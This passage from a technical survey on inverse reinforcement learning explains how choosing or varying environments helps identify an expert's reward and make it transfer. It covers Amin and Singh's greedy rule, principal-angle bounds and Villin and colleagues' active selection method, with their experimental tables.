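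The method takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments in total, where ε is the permitted error in each reward. For 100 states and ε = 0.01, each search takes 7 environments, or 21 in all. The method removes the experimental ambiguity and leaves only the choice of units, unless the expert is indifferent between all states. But it requires complete control over the dynamics and knowledge of the expert's whole policy in each environment.

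In practice, an experimenter can usually choose only from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for this case. For each candidate environment, the experimenter calculates how much of the compatible set's volume the expert's response would remove in the worst case, then chooses the environment where this is greatest. An environment never removes more volume later in a sequence than it would have removed earlier. Therefore, if some strategy can guarantee to remove a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule is guaranteed to come within ε of that volume with n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume.

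They tested the rule on 10 × 10 mazes, where the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. With the full policy observed in every maze, the largest error in any square's reward was as follows.

| How the experimenter chose mazes | Number of mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Best non-adaptive rule | 25 | 0.97 |
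| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is about as large as the smaller rewards themselves, so the observer might miss a square that holds one. With an error of 0.27, the observer can tell these squares from empty ones. The greedy rule did this well while comparing only 10 randomly generated mazes in each round.

Amin and Singh also ran a version in which the observer saw only trajectories. They show the results in a chart and give no error figures in the text. Because that version filled in the expert's unseen choices arbitrarily, it doesn't show how well adaptive choice works with the correct compatible set.

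### How far a reward transfers

Cao and colleagues' condition and the rank test give a yes or no answer when policies are known exactly, but the answer is a matter of degree when policies are estimated. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure that degree with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to flat sets of higher dimension.

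In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't change a soft-optimal expert's policy form a linear subspace. The subspaces for any two environments both contain the constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second angle measures how much the remaining ambiguities differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this angle controls how well a reward learned from two experts works in a new environment, and that a larger angle is better.

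For the two rooms, swapping the buttons gives a second angle of 53 degrees. If the experimenter instead makes each button fail one time in ten and lead to the other room, the angle is only about 5 degrees. When sampling noise allows an estimated reward to lie at a distance e from the rewards that fit each expert, its distance from the true reward, apart from a constant, is at most e/sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle. This bound is 2.2e for the swapped buttons and 24e for the unreliable ones. Both pairs of environments pass the rank test, but the second would need over a hundred times as many runs to reach the same bound, because e shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs.

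Transfer is even harder with a single expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that, unless the observer restricts the class of rewards, some environments arbitrarily close to the original will expose an error in the inferred reward. According to Villin and colleagues, the two-expert conditions also assume that the expert's behaviour covers each environment well.

### Choosing the next environment

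Villin and colleagues combine these ideas in a method that chooses environments from a fixed list. The expert is soft-optimal with a known entropy bonus, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each of n rounds, the observer picks an environment, records m runs there, and updates the weights by the min-max method, now summed over all rounds. The aim is a reward whose optimal policy performs well even in the worst environment on the list.

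The choice of environment depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how precisely runs in an environment determine the weights in each direction. The observer adds up the curvature from all previous rounds. For each candidate environment, it finds the direction in which the candidate's curvature is largest relative to that total. Villin and colleagues call this largest ratio the *information gain*.

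Suppose earlier rounds have given a total curvature of 50 in one direction and 0.5 in another. One candidate environment would add 1 in the first direction, and another would add 0.2 in the second. The gains are 1/50 = 0.02 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the observer picks the second candidate, although it adds less curvature in total.

The same ratio limits the loss from using the estimated reward. In any environment on the list, the loss is roughly the squared error in the weights, measured with that environment's curvature. This is at most the information gain times the same squared error measured with the accumulated curvature, which the data keep small. The reward might therefore perform worst in the environment with the largest gain, which is also where new runs help most.

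These calculations need a rough estimate of the weights to begin with, so the method starts with a warm-up that visits each environment in turn. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds, and m isn't too large, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of order

d*d_U/(nm),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of directions that the environments on the list can identify together, and d* is an effective dimension like the one in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rates. The length of the list appears only in the warm-up. For an observer who keeps visiting the environments in turn, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d_U. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee when the list is long and many of its environments are redundant.

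In an environment outside the list, the error has a second term that more data from the listed environments will not reduce. This term depends on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to directions that none of the listed environments identifies. If the observer assumes the wrong entropy weight, there is a further error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

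For runs of 10 steps, features of length at most 1, an entropy weight of 1, ten identifiable directions and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's published condition requires a warm-up of at least about two million runs, while the experiments used 100 runs. Villin and colleagues can't compute the required length in practice and set the warm-up to a third of the budget, so their results are evidence about the selection rule but don't test the theorem.

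The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in lists of ten. Active choice had no advantage when all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward. The table shows 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 new environments for two lists of differing environments. In the first list, all pairs differed by a similar amount, while in the second, some environments were close to each other and others were isolated.

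| Method, after 100 runs | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method of Buening and colleagues (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

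On the first list, most of the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing among them added little. On the second list, the choice mattered much more. In both cases, a reward learned in one environment did worse in new environments than a cloned policy. Inferring a reward outperformed cloning only when the recordings came from several environments.

In a second experiment, the list contained 100 mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 runs to match the accuracy of visiting the mazes in turn for 100 runs. It often chose mazes where walls blocked the way to every goal. A soft-optimal expert in an open maze of this kind moves completely at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.
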